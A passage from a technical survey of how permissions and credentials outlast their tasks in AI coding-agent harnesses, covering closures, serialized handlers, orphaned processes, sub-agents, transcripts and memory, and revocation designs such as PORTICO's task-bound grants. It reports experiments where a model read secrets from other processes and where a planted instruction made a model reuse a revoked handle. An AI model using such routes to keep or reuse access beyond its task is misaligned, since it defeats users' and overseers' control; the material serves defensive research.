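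A harness can avoid this by controlling the requests. *LACUNA* (2026) applies capture checking to programs with holes that generated code fills. Code in a hole can't invoke a capability missing from the lexical environment there, so a programmer could stop that code from opening new blocks by leaving out the capability needed to do so. A coding agent called ATC, which builds on TACIT, instead denies access by default and grants it temporarily or for a session. A grant for a whole session can still outlast the task.

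The wrapper for secrets allows a leak much like the one in the invoice program. TACIT's newer version lets code send a `Classified` string to a permitted host as a login header, without ever reading it. Suppose an invoicing key is in a secret file, and the configuration permits the agent to contact the service:

```scala
// First turn: the invoice task
val key = requestFileSystem("/project") {
  readClassified("secrets/billing.key")
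}

// Later turn: the user is booking a holiday
requestNetwork(Set("billing.example.com")) {
  httpGet("https://billing.example.com/invoices/2210",
    secretHeaders = Map("Authorization" -> key.map("Bearer " + _)))
}
```

Both pieces of code follow the rules. A `Classified` string is a value, not a capability, so it may leave its block and stay in the session. The agent never sees the key, but it still gets the invoice. If the user deletes the key file between the two turns, the second request still works because the session has its own copy of the key.

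## What lexical scope does not contain in a running agent

The billing key in TACIT's session outlasted its task because the compiler treated it as an ordinary value. Python's compiler treats every value this way. Even if a programmer gives `token` the narrowest possible scope, other code may still read it from outside the function or send a copy to another machine. In many agents the credential isn't in a closure at all, because a child process has a copy or the model has seen it as text.

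Of the four conditions for a leaked permission, these routes preserve retention, invocation or both. They do not affect whether the service accepts the credential or whether the user's reason for the grant has lapsed.

### Reading a closure from outside

Python's standard library includes *inspect*, a module for examining a running program. According to its documentation, the module's `getclosurevars` function takes another function and returns the current values of the outside names that function uses, grouped into closure variables, globals and built-ins.

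```python
import inspect

handler = registry["read_invoice"]
inspect.getclosurevars(handler).nonlocals    # {"token": "..."}
```

The expression `__closure__[0].cell_contents`, which de Gaye gives in a comment on Python's issue tracker, does the same job but requires the variable's position. Extension modules written in C can read a cell's contents by calling `PyCell_Get`, which Python's *Cell Objects* documentation describes.

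Inspection also weakens the revocable forwarder. While the invoice task is running, `getclosurevars(forwarder).nonlocals["target"]` returns `read_invoice` itself. Code that saves this reference can keep calling the handler after the harness calls `revoke`, which clears only the forwarder's variable. Capability languages prevent this by making closures opaque. In Python, the forwarder protects against accidental reuse, such as by a forgotten retry queue, but not against a model that writes and runs its own code in the harness's process. A model that can only make structured tool calls cannot run `inspect`.

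A token can also stay behind in an error. Suppose the harness saves exceptions so that a developer can study them later:

```python
failures = []

def run_tool(name, arguments):
    try:
        return registry[name](**arguments)
    except Exception as error:
        failures.append(error)
        return "The tool failed."
```

A Python exception refers to a traceback, which refers to the frames of the calls that were in progress when the error occurred. If the invoicing service is down, the saved exception keeps the `read_invoice` frame and probably the frame of `billing.get_invoice`, which received the token as a parameter. Deleting the handler from the registry affects neither frame. Even setting the closure's `token` to `None` would not help, since the `get_invoice` frame has its own reference to the string. The `inspect` documentation warns that keeping frames can make objects live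 much longer, and mentions `frame.clear()` for programs that save a frame to print a traceback later. A saved frame retains the token, but it provides a way to read invoices only if some code extracts the token.

The next function does more, although it contains no closure at all:

```python
async def watch_invoice(id, token):
    while True:
        await asyncio.sleep(3600)            # wait an hour
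        check_payment(billing.get_invoice(id, token))
```

Here `token` is an ordinary parameter, so it lasts as long as its call, and this call lasts until somebody cancels it. Between checks, Python suspends the function and keeps its frame, and the event loop resumes it every hour. Retention and invocation therefore both hold, even if the harness has emptied its registry. During the wait, any code with a reference to the suspended call could read the token using `inspect.getcoroutinelocals`.

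### Closures that travel as data

To store an object or send it to another machine, a program serializes it, or turns it into bytes. Python programs usually do this with `pickle`. According to Python's *What can be pickled and unpickled?*, `pickle` records a function only by its name and the name of its module, without its code or attributes. The program that loads the bytes has to import the module and find the function there. `read_invoice` exists only inside a call to `start_task`, so no import can find it, and `pickle` raises an error. As a result, `pickle` does not copy the token out of the process, though the rule was not meant as a security measure.

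The package cloudpickle removes this limit. It can serialize lambda functions and functions defined interactively. It is mainly used in cluster computing, where programs send code to other machines. A nested function needs its captured values to work there, so cloudpickle serializes those too.

```python
import cloudpickle, pickle

data = cloudpickle.dumps(registry["read_invoice"])   # the bytes contain the token
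copy = pickle.loads(data)                            # possibly on another machine
copy(2210)                                           # returns an invoice
```

A harness might serialize a handler to run slow tools on a separate server. The token captured in the handler's closure is then readable in the serialized bytes and in any job queue that stores them. Deleting the original handler leaves the copy working.

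Revocation doesn't affect the copy either. If the registry contains a forwarder, `cloudpickle` copies the forwarder, its variable `target`, and the handler and token behind it. The copy has its own `target`, so a later call to `revoke` on the first machine changes nothing on the second. The package's developers strongly discourage using it for long-term storage, and the bytes load only under the same version of Python. A saved copy may eventually stop working for that reason, but the end of a task doesn't disable it.

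Programmers who want to keep using `pickle` can replace the closure with `functools.partial(billing.get_invoice, token=token)`, which fills in the token argument beforehand. `pickle` accepts this and stores the function by name and the token by value, so replacing the closure makes the token easier to copy.

### Server functions in Next.js

Next.js, a framework for building websites, routinely sends captured variables over the network. Its server actions are functions that run on the server when, for example, a visitor presses a button. An action defined inside the function that builds the page is a closure. According to the Next.js data-security guide, the server encrypts the captured variables, sends them to the visitor's browser, and receives them back when the visitor triggers the action.

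The server therefore has no cell to clear. If an action captured an access token, the visitor could not read the token but could still make the server use it by triggering the action. The guide recommends against relying on encryption alone to protect sensitive values.

Next.js generates a new key for each action whenever developers build the site, and an action works only with the build it came from. A new build is therefore a kind of revocation, but its timing is unrelated to what any visitor is doing. Operators who run a site on several servers can set one key for all of them that stays the same across builds. A rebuild alone then no longer makes old captured values unreadable.

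The guide also gives an example of program text that looks safer than it is. Adapted to invoices, it looks like this:

```jsx
export default async function InvoicePage() {
  const user = await currentUser()
  if (!user.mayDelete) redirect("/login")

  async function removeInvoice(id) {
    "use server"
    await billing.remove(id)
  }
  return <InvoiceList onRemove={removeInvoice} />
}
```

The browser calls `removeInvoice` in a later request that does not run the permission check again, even though the function stands below that check in the code. The check establishes that the visitor had permission when the server built the page, which may have been hours earlier. If an administrator has since withdrawn the visitor's right to delete invoices, the open page can still delete them. One Next.js guide advises programmers to check permission again inside every action, and a second adds that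 the framework's own protections are no substitute.

### Tests on three coding agents

A programming language's rules have no effect on copies outside the program. Most of the evidence about such copies comes from one study, *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared coding agents with operating systems. (Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor.) The study tested three terminal-based agents, Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0.

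Every run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment for running programs, with no internet access. The researchers gave each product its task on the command line and afterwards examined the container's processes, files and saved session. All three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, through a relay that kept the model's API key outside the container. In some runs the model made its own decisions, and in others a script replaced it and made the tool calls, to show what a harness permits regardless of what a model decides.

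These results bear on leftover permissions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does stopping a background task end its process? | Claude Code: no. Codex CLI: yes. Gemini CLI: no stop tool. (5 runs each) |
| Do sub-agents have their parent's permissions? | Yes, in 45 of 45 runs |
| Can a process read the environment variables of another process of the same user? | Yes, in 3 of 3 scripted runs |
| Does fetched content stay in the transcript after the task? | Yes, in 15 of 15 runs |
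| Does a resumed session keep its permission mode? | No, in 3 of 3 runs |
| Does ordinary inspection find data left behind after a task? | No, in 15 of 15 runs |

The researchers did not track a service credential from the moment a user granted it until after the task. They used harmless files and markers, and their container had no internet access, so it could not have presented a token to an outside service. The results show where data, processes and permissions persist. A credential in the same place would probably persist too, but the tests do not show whether anyone could still use it.

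The samples are also small. If something happens in all five of five runs, the 95% confidence interval that Li and colleagues use still extends down to a true rate of 57%. They tested only behavior they could safely observe in a container and prioritized questions they could not answer from the documentation, so the results are not a random sample of how the products behave.

### Environment variables and credential files

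Environment variables, the settings that a process gets from the operating system, have no connection with a closure's environment. When one process starts another, the new process normally receives a copy of the whole set. In this example, `invoice-watcher` is an imaginary program that checks for payments:

```python
import os, subprocess

def start_task(token):
    os.environ["BILLING_TOKEN"] = token
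    subprocess.Popen(["invoice-watcher"])
    del os.environ["BILLING_TOKEN"]
```

Only code inside `start_task` can refer to `token` by name, the function creates no closure, and its last line removes the variable. The watcher still has the token because the operating system copied it when the watcher started, and `del` removes only the parent's copy. Retention holds for as long as the watcher runs, and invocation also holds if the watcher acts on its own or accepts requests.

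Li and colleagues found no isolation of such credentials in agents. Every tool process, sub-agent and tool server inherits them. Linux also normally lets a process read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, through files in the `/proc` directory. None of the three products blocked this, and a scripted process did it under all of them.

The researchers then asked the model to read a secret from another process in this way. It printed the secret in five of five runs with Codex CLI and four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, it masked the secret every time before printing. Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the model rather than the harness, so it could change with the next model. But all three products used the same model, so differences in their instructions or tool descriptions presumably also affected the result. This experiment comes closest of the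 set to testing credentials, but it shows exposure while a process is running, not that a secret remained usable after its task.

The `/proc` files can mislead an auditor because each is a snapshot from when the program started and never shows values the program assigns later. Li and colleagues discovered this when a test gave a false result. In the example above, the harness's file would not show `BILLING_TOKEN` even between the assignment and the `del`, but the watcher's file would show it until the watcher exits. A developer can avoid the problem by giving `Popen` an explicit `env` argument with only the variables the new process needs.

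Credential files are even less connected to scope, since any process with the user's file access can open them by path. Hu and colleagues point out that a tool normally inherits the agent's file access, including access to the user's credentials. But it receives the user's request only if the harness passes it as an argument. By default, then, a tool can read a token for a service it has no reason to contact, and has no information about its task.

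### Background jobs and scheduled tasks

An agent often starts a long command in the background, such as a test suite or a local web server. The harness gives the job an identifier so that the model can stop it later. Li and colleagues found that this identifier may refer to a wrapper, the shell that launched the command, and not to the command itself:

```
harness
  └── shell                  (the identifier refers to this)
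        └── invoice-watcher  (this process has the token)
```

If the harness ends only the shell, the watcher becomes an orphan. The operating system assigns it to `init`, the first process on the machine, and it keeps running.

Claude Code's stop command reported success and deleted the task from its table, but the process was still running under `init`. A user checking the task list would have thought the job was over. Codex CLI sent Ctrl-C to the job's terminal session and stopped exactly the right task, so an agent can stop background tasks reliably. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Li and colleagues have notified the vendors, and later versions may differ.

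A surviving job like the watcher needs no closure or handler. It has its own copy of the token, and its own loop takes the place of a caller, so retention and invocation both hold without further action by the model. Deleting `read_invoice` from the registry does not affect it. The experiment established only that the process survived, and a job without a credential, such as a test suite, would survive in the same way without leaking anything.

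The evidence is weaker for scheduled tasks, because the researchers showed that a schedule can outlast a session but not that it then runs. In Claude Code, a scheduled task was still there after the session resumed, so something could in principle invoke it. But it did not run during the 200 seconds the researchers waited, in a mode without the interactive interface.

### Long-lived tool servers

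Many harnesses start a tool server once and send it requests for as long as they run. A server for the invoicing service might begin like this:

```python
TOKEN = os.environ["BILLING_TOKEN"]          # runs once, when the server starts

def read_invoice(id):
    return billing.get_invoice(id, TOKEN)
```

This server, like others that take their credentials from the environment, doesn't need a closure to keep its token. `TOKEN` is a global variable, so it stays in memory and can be used until somebody stops the server.

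If the user deletes the token from the settings file while the server is running, the server keeps using the copy it made at startup. Stopping the server ends its access, but may interrupt another conversation that uses it.

Li and colleagues concluded from their review that agents load such servers from a startup configuration and cannot unload them during a run, and that tools are available globally rather than for one task at a time. They did not test either point, and a single product with a working unload command would be a counterexample.

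### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task. Li and colleagues had a parent agent and its sub-agent each try to write a file outside the project's directory, and the sub-agent succeeded exactly when its parent did. A developer might expect their permissions to be separate, because a sub-agent typically has its own conversation with the model. The result held in all 45 runs, which covered three permission modes in each of three products, five times each. A script made the tool calls, so the five repetitions mainly confirm that the harnesses behave consistently, and the nine combinations of product and mode are more informative than the total number of runs.

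A sub-agent gets its parent's permission without a closure, either from the harness, which applies the same mode to both agents, or from the operating system, which gives both the same user's rights. This preserves invocation, because the sub-agent can also cause the effect. It may preserve retention too, if the sub-agent's tools run with the parent's environment variables.

Inheritance is not a leak while the parent's task continues, since the sub-agent is working on part of it. It would be a leak only if the sub-agent kept the permission after the task ended or after the user restricted the parent. The experiment tested neither case. The second could happen if the harness copies the parent's mode when it creates a sub-agent instead of looking it up on every call. Tightening the parent's permissions would then leave the sub-agent's unchanged, just as overwriting a variable leaves a closure's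 private copy unchanged. The experiment also covered only permission to write files, not whether a sub-agent could use its parent's token for a service.

### Text in the context, transcript and notes

A tool that includes a token in its output discloses that secret to the model, which can use it even after the handler is gone. The model's context then holds the token, as a captured variable did before.

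The text also spreads to other places. Li and colleagues had the agents fetch a web page and searched the container after the task. In all 15 runs, the page's content was still in the session transcript, which the product reloads when the user resumes the session. In an earlier version of the test, two of the agents never received the page, so they appeared not to have kept its content. The researchers corrected this before reporting their results.

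The experiment used a web page rather than a credential, and it did not test whether the product filters out strings that look like keys before saving a transcript. Without such a filter, a token in a tool's output would stay in the transcript as the page did.

Notes last even longer. In scripted runs of all three products, text that an agent had written to a memory file was part of the model's input in the next session. A note in the user's memory file, rather than a project's, reappeared in every project. Deleting the file still left a copy of the text in the transcript. A user who deletes a token from an agent's notes may therefore still have a copy of it on the same disk.

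Some agents use a searchable database instead of a file. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Short-term memory covers recent steps of the current session, and the agent clears it when a new session begins, but long-term memory persists. After each step, the agent stores the input, which may be a tool's response, and the action the model chose, sometimes as a summary. At later steps, it retrieves a fixed number of the stored records closest in meaning to the new input.

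This retrieval is based on similarity, regardless of which task a memory came from. Suppose the agent stored an error message from the invoice task, and the message contained the token. Weeks later, the user asks whether a hotel has sent its invoice. The old message is about invoices too, so the agent may retrieve it and put the token back into the model's context. If the agent had stored only a summary, such as "the invoicing service refused the request", the token would probably be gone.

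Telling the model to stop using the token only adds text to its context. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents lost standing constraints when they compacted their context (shortened it to fit the model's limit). Compaction might also remove the token, but nothing guarantees that the instruction will last as long as the token does.

### What ended with the session or the process

The results on permission modes were more favorable. A mode determines how much an agent may do without asking the user. A resumed session did not restore the mode along with the conversation, although the documentation had led Li and colleagues to expect that it would. A user who had let the agent work without approval would have to choose that setting again, so the permission actually ended with the session.

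A token in the transcript is only partly protected. Resuming the session returns the token to the model's input, but the stricter mode may require the agent to ask before running a command that uses it. Zhang and colleagues found that some products store separate rules about which commands or tools the user has allowed, so other approvals can still carry over.

Li and colleagues also inspected files and processes by ordinary means and found no data left behind after a task in any of 15 runs. This search was part of their process memory tests, and a different test covered the transcripts that kept the fetched pages. They do not take the lack of leftover data as proof that a protection exists, because they did not examine physical memory and their sampling of running processes missed one of 15 short-lived helpers in a related experiment.

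When a process exits, the operating system reclaims its memory, including any closures, saved exceptions or suspended calls. If a token existed only there, ordinary programs can no longer reach it. A harness that runs each task's tools in a separate process, and ends that process and all its descendants when the task ends, therefore limits access to the token more reliably than one that relies on a function ending. The harness still has to keep the token out of everything the process writes or returns.

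## Withdrawing permissions when a subgoal ends

Ending a process removes its permissions reliably, but often too late. An agent may need a file for only ten minutes of a task that takes all afternoon, but the process that runs its tools has to continue until the task ends. To withdraw the permission after ten minutes, the harness needs an event that marks the end of the subgoal and a rule that removes the permission when that event occurs.

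Little research on agents has dealt with this step. *Always-On Agents* surveys how agents write, retrieve, update, forget, audit and roll back stored state, including permissions. The research it covers, 435 works in all, focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or giving it up. One likely reason is that researchers usually build and test agents that reset after every task and so have no state to give up. The survey mainly covers work from 2023 to 2026 on agents with lasting state, and it doesn't claim to be complete. The gap it describes is therefore in agent research, not in computer science as a whole. Redell was already analyzing revocation in 1974.

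Santos-Grueiro addresses the gap for coding agents with PORTICO. It is a reference monitor, a component that checks every tool call before it can take effect. The model proposes calls and can request more access, but PORTICO treats everything the model writes as untrusted.

### The task contract

Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract, a file that lists what the task needs and when each temporary permission should end. PORTICO compiles the contract into a policy with four parts, P = (E₀, Γ, Λ, G). In Santos-Grueiro's main example, a programmer wants to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`.

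| Part of the policy | Symbol | In the timeout task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial permissions | E₀ | Read and edit the API file and its test, and run that test |
| Grant rules | Γ | On request, read and edit the serialization file and read its test |
| Closure rules | Λ | End the grant when the tests pass, the subgoal is complete or the current phase ends |
| Global denials | G | Never read `notes/packaging.md`, change `requirements.txt` or contact any network host |

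A grant rule only lets the model request access, so the model can't invent a permission that the contract's author left out.

PORTICO also needs a catalog that maps each tool call to the resource it touches and its effect. This is easy for a tool that reads one file, but a shell command can read several files, delete another and contact a server. PORTICO therefore extracts the file names, network destinations and kind of command before comparing them with the policy. If it can't classify a command, it denies the command or requires explicit approval.

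### Requests, grants and handles

Suppose the model has reached the point where it needs the serialization file. Getting access takes two turns:

1. The model requests access to the file. The request doesn't read or change anything.
2. PORTICO looks for a matching grant rule. If it finds one, it opens a grant and creates handles, which are short labels such as `g0001:r1`.
3. The new handles appear among the model's options on its next turn.
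4. The model invokes a tool with a handle. PORTICO checks that the grant is still open and covers this resource and effect, and only then runs the tool.

These handles are epoch-bound, meaning PORTICO accepts each one only during the grant episode in which PORTICO issued it. The same idea works for the invoice program, where `read_invoice` is a handler that already has its token.

```python
import itertools

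grants = {}                              # handle -> handler, open grants only
numbers = itertools.count(1)

def open_grant(handler):
    handle = f"g{next(numbers):04}"
    grants[handle] = handler
    return handle                        # the model sees only this text

def invoke(handle, *arguments):
    if handle not in grants:
        raise PermissionError("stale handle")
    return grants[handle](*arguments)

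def close_grant(handle):
    grants.pop(handle, None)

handle = open_grant(read_invoice)        # "g0001"
invoke(handle, 1041)                     # returns the invoice
close_grant(handle)
invoke(handle, 2210)                     # PermissionError: stale handle
```

PORTICO makes its own handles stricter by tying each one to a task, an epoch, a resource, a privilege and an effect, so a handle for reading a file can't be used to write to it.

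A handle is text, so like an access token it can end up in the model's context, the session transcript and the agent's notes. Copies there do no harm, because a handle works only with the harness's table of open grants. A person who copies `g0001` to another machine can't use it to call the invoicing service. When the harness closes the grant, every copy of the handle stops working, as with a revocable forwarder. The harness also never reuses a handle's number, so a retried call from the invoice task can't reach a handler registered later for another customer.

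`close_grant` does not affect code that refers to `read_invoice` directly, or a background job with its own copy of the token. PORTICO has the same limit, since its guarantees apply only to calls that pass through the monitor. Santos-Grueiro packaged the approach as an MCP server that coding agents can connect to, but an agent that kept its built-in file tools could presumably open the serialization file without a handle.

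### The timeout task step by step

| Step | What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task starts | It offers the API file, the API test and the command that runs the test |
| 1 | The model tries to read the packaging notes | It denies the call |
| 2 | The model requests access to the serialization file | It opens a grant and adds handles to the model's next set of options |
| 3 | The model reads the file and then edits it, using the handles | It permits both calls |
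| 4 | The tests pass | It closes the grant and removes the handles |
| 5 | The model tries an old handle again | It denies the call because the handle is stale |
| 6 | The model tries to read the packaging notes again | It denies the call |

The two denials at the end have different causes. The packaging notes were never part of the task, so a fixed list of permitted files would also have blocked access to them. The serialization file was part of the task for a while, so a fixed list would have had to include it from the beginning, and the model could then have used it at step 1 or step 5 as well as at step 3.

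Step 4 works because of the order in which PORTICO does things. When it receives a call from the model, it first processes any events that have arrived since the last call and closes the grants that those events end. It then works out the current permissions from scratch, using the initial ones and the grants that are still open. Only after that does it check the new call. If the tests pass and the model immediately tries to edit the serialization file again, PORTICO has already closed the grant by the time it considers the edit. (A call that PORTICO has permitted but that hasn't finished is a separate problem.)

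Closing the grant prevents only further reads and writes. What the model read at step 3 stays in its context, so it can still quote the file.

After step 4 the rest of the task can continue, because the API file and its test are still available. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent repairing a renderer gets access to a note while it inspects the problem. It loses that access when the inspection ends, but it can still use the source file and the test it needs for the repair.

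### The no-stale-use property

The trace illustrates a property that Santos-Grueiro calls "no-stale-use". If a grant closes before a given turn, calls that depend only on that grant must not appear among the model's options on that turn. If the model replays an old handle anyway, PORTICO must reject it before it has any effect.

The formal version treats a capability as a pair, α = (β, κ). The first part, β, describes an operation, such as reading `src/serialization.py` with the file-reading tool during the patching phase of the timeout task. The second part, κ, records where the permission came from, either the initial permissions or a particular grant with its epoch and handle. V_t is the set of capabilities that the model can use on turn t. PORTICO includes α in this set only if

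global_ok(α) ∧ phase_ok(α) ∧ (init(α) ∨ live(α))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The capability must break no global denial, belong to the current phase, and be either an initial permission or part of an open grant. For a temporary capability, the closure property is then

∀t ≥ c, α ∉ V_t

Here c is the first turn after PORTICO processes the event that ends α's grant. From turn c on, α is never in the set.

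The formula still allows a later grant of access to the serialization file. That grant would create a new capability, α′, with the same β but a different κ, so the new handle would work while the old one remained invalid. A definition based on β alone would have to either forbid the second grant or let it make the old handle valid again.

PORTICO satisfies the property if every call goes through the monitor and the catalog describes each call correctly. On the first turn, V contains only initial permissions. On every later turn, PORTICO removes the closed grants before it recomputes V, so they can't contribute to it.

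It also assumes that the contract is right, which is harder to check. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes the ideal relation J, which holds when the task justifies a capability, from the relation that PORTICO computes from the contract. Only the second is enforceable. If the contract specifies the wrong closing event, the formula still holds, but the permission can outlast its reason by hours. In one test, Santos-Grueiro deliberately changed the timeout contract to offer the packaging notes on request, and the expected violation occurred.

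### Who may declare a subgoal finished

PORTICO uses events as a substitute for knowing whether the user still needs a permission, and it accepts them only from certain sources:

| Event | Source | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | A test process that PORTICO started | Close a grant |
| The end of a subgoal or phase | The orchestrator, the program that manages the workflow, or the runtime's own state | Close a grant |
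| An approval or withdrawal | A person using an authenticated interface, or a policy hook | Open or close a grant |
| A statement that the subgoal is complete | The model | Nothing |

The model's statement has no effect, even if it uses the exact name of the orchestrator's event. PORTICO logs it as ordinary text. A model that has read a malicious file might repeat whatever the file's author wanted. If a system acted on the model's statements, the file could keep a permission open by getting the model to write that it needed more time. The file could also end a permission the model still needed by getting it to write that the work was done.

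Once an episode has closed, PORTICO grants the same operation again only after a fresh trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase. TACIT is more permissive, since the agent's code can usually open another block for the same directory.

An event from a trusted source may still not mean what the contract's author intended. Passing tests, for example, may cover only half of what the user wanted. An agent that could edit the test that closes its own grant might also keep that test failing, deliberately or by accident, and so keep the permission. In the timeout task, the agent can edit the API test but only read the serialization test. The contract also ends the grant when the phase ends, even if the test is still failing.

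The orchestrator raises a similar difficulty. Santos-Grueiro treats it as trusted, which is reasonable for a conventional program that follows a fixed workflow. But if a developer uses a second language model as the orchestrator, its signal that a subgoal has ended is also model output that a malicious document could influence.

A test can end a coding subgoal without anyone having to judge what the user wants, but most office work has no such test. To end the subgoal of checking an invoice, the harness would have to wait for the user to press a button or for a workflow program to move on to the next item. Santos-Grueiro didn't test PORTICO with browsers, databases or online services such as the invoicing system.

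### The same grants without revocation

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of closing grants by comparing PORTICO with a version that never closes them. Both versions started with the same permissions and received the same grants on the same turns. In the main comparison, both completed the task in all 10 runs and stayed within the contract's scope. The agents then tried to use the old permission again.

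| What the agent tried after closure | Attempts | Succeeded with PORTICO | Succeeded without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Writing to a file, in fixed traces | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing files or git data, or contacting a network host, with a scripted agent | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The same kinds of action, with a live model | 6 | 0 | 6 |

This perfect split follows largely from the design. The comparison system accepts old handles because Santos-Grueiro removed the code that makes PORTICO reject them. The results confirm that the mechanism works as intended for several kinds of effect. They don't measure how often agents misuse old access, because every trial included an attempt to do so. Santos-Grueiro describes the fixed traces as a check that the system follows its protocol, and warns against reading the other trials as estimates of how often an attack would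 succeed.

The live-model trials come closest to a realistic failure. The model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used a handle once for legitimate work and then received a planted instruction to use it again after closure. When the handle still worked, the forbidden effect occurred in all six cases. But the instruction was planted to produce this behavior, and six cases with one fairly small model aren't enough to tell what a stronger model would do, or whether any model would reuse the handle without prompting.

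At closure, PORTICO removes the handle from the model's options and rejects the handle if the model uses it anyway. To separate these two effects, Santos-Grueiro built a version that kept the broader set of options visible but applied the same checks to every call. That version also allowed no forbidden effects, so rejecting the call is enough to enforce the closure.

The experiments give a good reason to check handles at the moment of use, but no consistent evidence that hiding options makes the model behave better. Hiding them might reduce wasted effort, since a model that sees an option may keep trying it. In 20 runs on tasks that continued after a closure, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals, while the version with everything visible blocked 84. But on eight other tasks, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other version blocked 39.

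### What bounded permissions cost

Santos-Grueiro measured the drawbacks mainly in Suite B, a set of 37 coding tasks that often require temporary access to additional files. The same Qwen model attempted each task five times under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| A fixed list of permissions | 0.97 | 0.92 |
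| A sandbox | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| PORTICO with initial permissions only | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Temporary grants let the agent do most of the work that was impossible with only its initial permissions. PORTICO still completed fewer runs than the fixed list and the sandbox, at 161 of 185 compared with 180. The perfect scope scores are weaker evidence than the completion rates because the same contract determined both what PORTICO allowed and what counted as a violation.

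Revocation explains only part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.97, since PORTICO also gives the agent narrower permissions than the other arrangements do, even while a grant is open. Santos-Grueiro analyzed 80 unsuccessful runs and attributed 30 to excessive caution around suspicious material, 20 to grants that covered too little, 15 to missing request options, and 15 to model instability. None of these categories is about closing a grant too soon.

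Supplementary runs on real Python projects come closer to isolating how much withdrawing permissions reduces task success. Each result combines the runs for one contract with one model. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 such combinations and stayed within the contract's scope in all 42. A version that kept permissions for the whole task succeeded in all 42.

Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that closed a grant too early or had no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that failed to request a new grant. But in the main runs on 14 real-project contracts, PORTICO and all five alternatives completed every task.

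In the timeout task, PORTICO could close the grant too early. If it closes the grant once the tests pass, and the model then finds that the serialization file's documentation still describes the old behavior, the model can't correct it, even though the correction is part of the job. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding a trusted event that reopens access, or splitting the work into two episodes. Keeping the permission for the whole task would also solve the problem, but the permission would again linger after the subgoal ends.

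If a permission is withdrawn too early, the unfinished task is visible, but people may not notice a permission that has lasted too long. That is a fair reason to withdraw permissions early when a mistake could be serious. It is a weaker reason for routine work, where a user who has several edits blocked in a day may respond by writing broader contracts.

Somebody also has to write those contracts. Eight templates covered all 70 episodes in Santos-Grueiro's collection and reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures in a test on held-out episodes. That suggests a team with similar tasks wouldn't have to write each contract from scratch. But Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one. For an assistant that receives a new kind of request every few minutes, the work of writing and reviewing contracts could determine whether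 the method is practical.

### Permissions attached to an agent process

Another approach attaches permissions to the agent instead of to a subgoal. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that represents each agent as a process with an identity, a memory, a set of tools and a list of capabilities. The process can start, pause, resume and exit. It is modeled on an operating-system process but isn't one.

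A capability in Agent libOS is a record in the runtime's database. It specifies the process that may use it, the resource, the permitted operations, who issued it, and any expiry date or limit on uses. Protected operations, such as writing a file or calling a remote service, go through a small set of trusted functions that check these records every time. Revoking a capability therefore makes the next operation that depends on it fail, even if the model can still see the tool for it.

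An agent can load a "skill", a package of instructions and tools, and unload it later. Because tools and permissions are separate, unloading removes the tools from the model's view but doesn't revoke capabilities that the process already has. If another tool can perform the same operation, the agent can still carry it out. A developer who wants permissions to end with a subgoal has to revoke them explicitly or set a limit when issuing them. For a single action, a person can approve a capability that works only once.

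Whether capabilities are revoked at exit depends on the resource. Objects in the agent's memory have owners and a lifecycle, and when the runtime releases an object, it also revokes any capabilities for it. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, contains no matching rule for files and remote services. A process that has exited can't make further calls, so its capabilities for those resources should be unusable in practice. But it may have delegated some of them to a child process, which can continue with its own work.

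A permission can also outlast a process through saved state. Agent libOS can turn a checkpoint, a snapshot of an agent's internal state, into an image from which new agents start. The image lists the original agent's external capabilities only as a description of what a new agent may need, so someone must grant them again. This is much safer than serializing a tool handler with cloudpickle, which copies the captured token along with the code. Restoring a checkpoint directly, by contrast, requires administrative authority because the snapshot includes the capabilities of the saved processes.

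Zhang tested the runtime with 27 scripted tasks, including attempts to read secrets, bypass shell restrictions, and gain permissions by loading skills or starting child processes. Agent libOS allowed none of the unauthorized effects, but it also refused 7.0% of the effects it should have allowed. In three deliberately simple alternatives, 58.1% of the effects that occurred were unauthorized. A later version of the paper used 33 tasks, and when Zhang disabled the rule that narrows a child process's permissions, one of 120 effects was unauthorized. These tests cover how an agent acquires permissions. Unlike PORTICO's experiments, they don't test whether something can use what a process left behind after finishing its work.

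Other proposals specify more fully what should happen when an agent terminates. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends fixed cleanup rules under which the system revokes the agent's tokens, closes its sessions, cancels outstanding tool requests and saves a final audit record. Revoking the tokens would invalidate even copies that no handle or capability record controls.

These rules help only if the agent terminates. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, separates an agent's lasting identity from its running instance, so the agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority. That is useful for an assistant that works for the same person for months. But if the invoice permission belongs to the assistant's identity, restarting the assistant doesn't remove it. A developer could instead start a separate agent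 process for each subgoal and end that process when a trusted event arrives, which would give Agent libOS roughly the same boundary as a PORTICO grant.

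## How long the credential itself stays valid

When a task ends, a harness can switch off its forwarders, close its grants and stop its processes, but a copy of the token in a transcript or on another machine will still work until the invoicing service refuses it. This is because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means a service gives access to whoever presents the string.

### Access tokens, refresh tokens and revocation

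In OAuth, an authorization server signs the user in and issues an access token, sometimes with a refresh token. The service that holds the user's data accepts only the access token, while the refresh token goes back to the authorization server.

A program can also give up a token before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for this. The program sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it. The standard requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

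The difference comes from the two main ways in which services check access tokens:

```python
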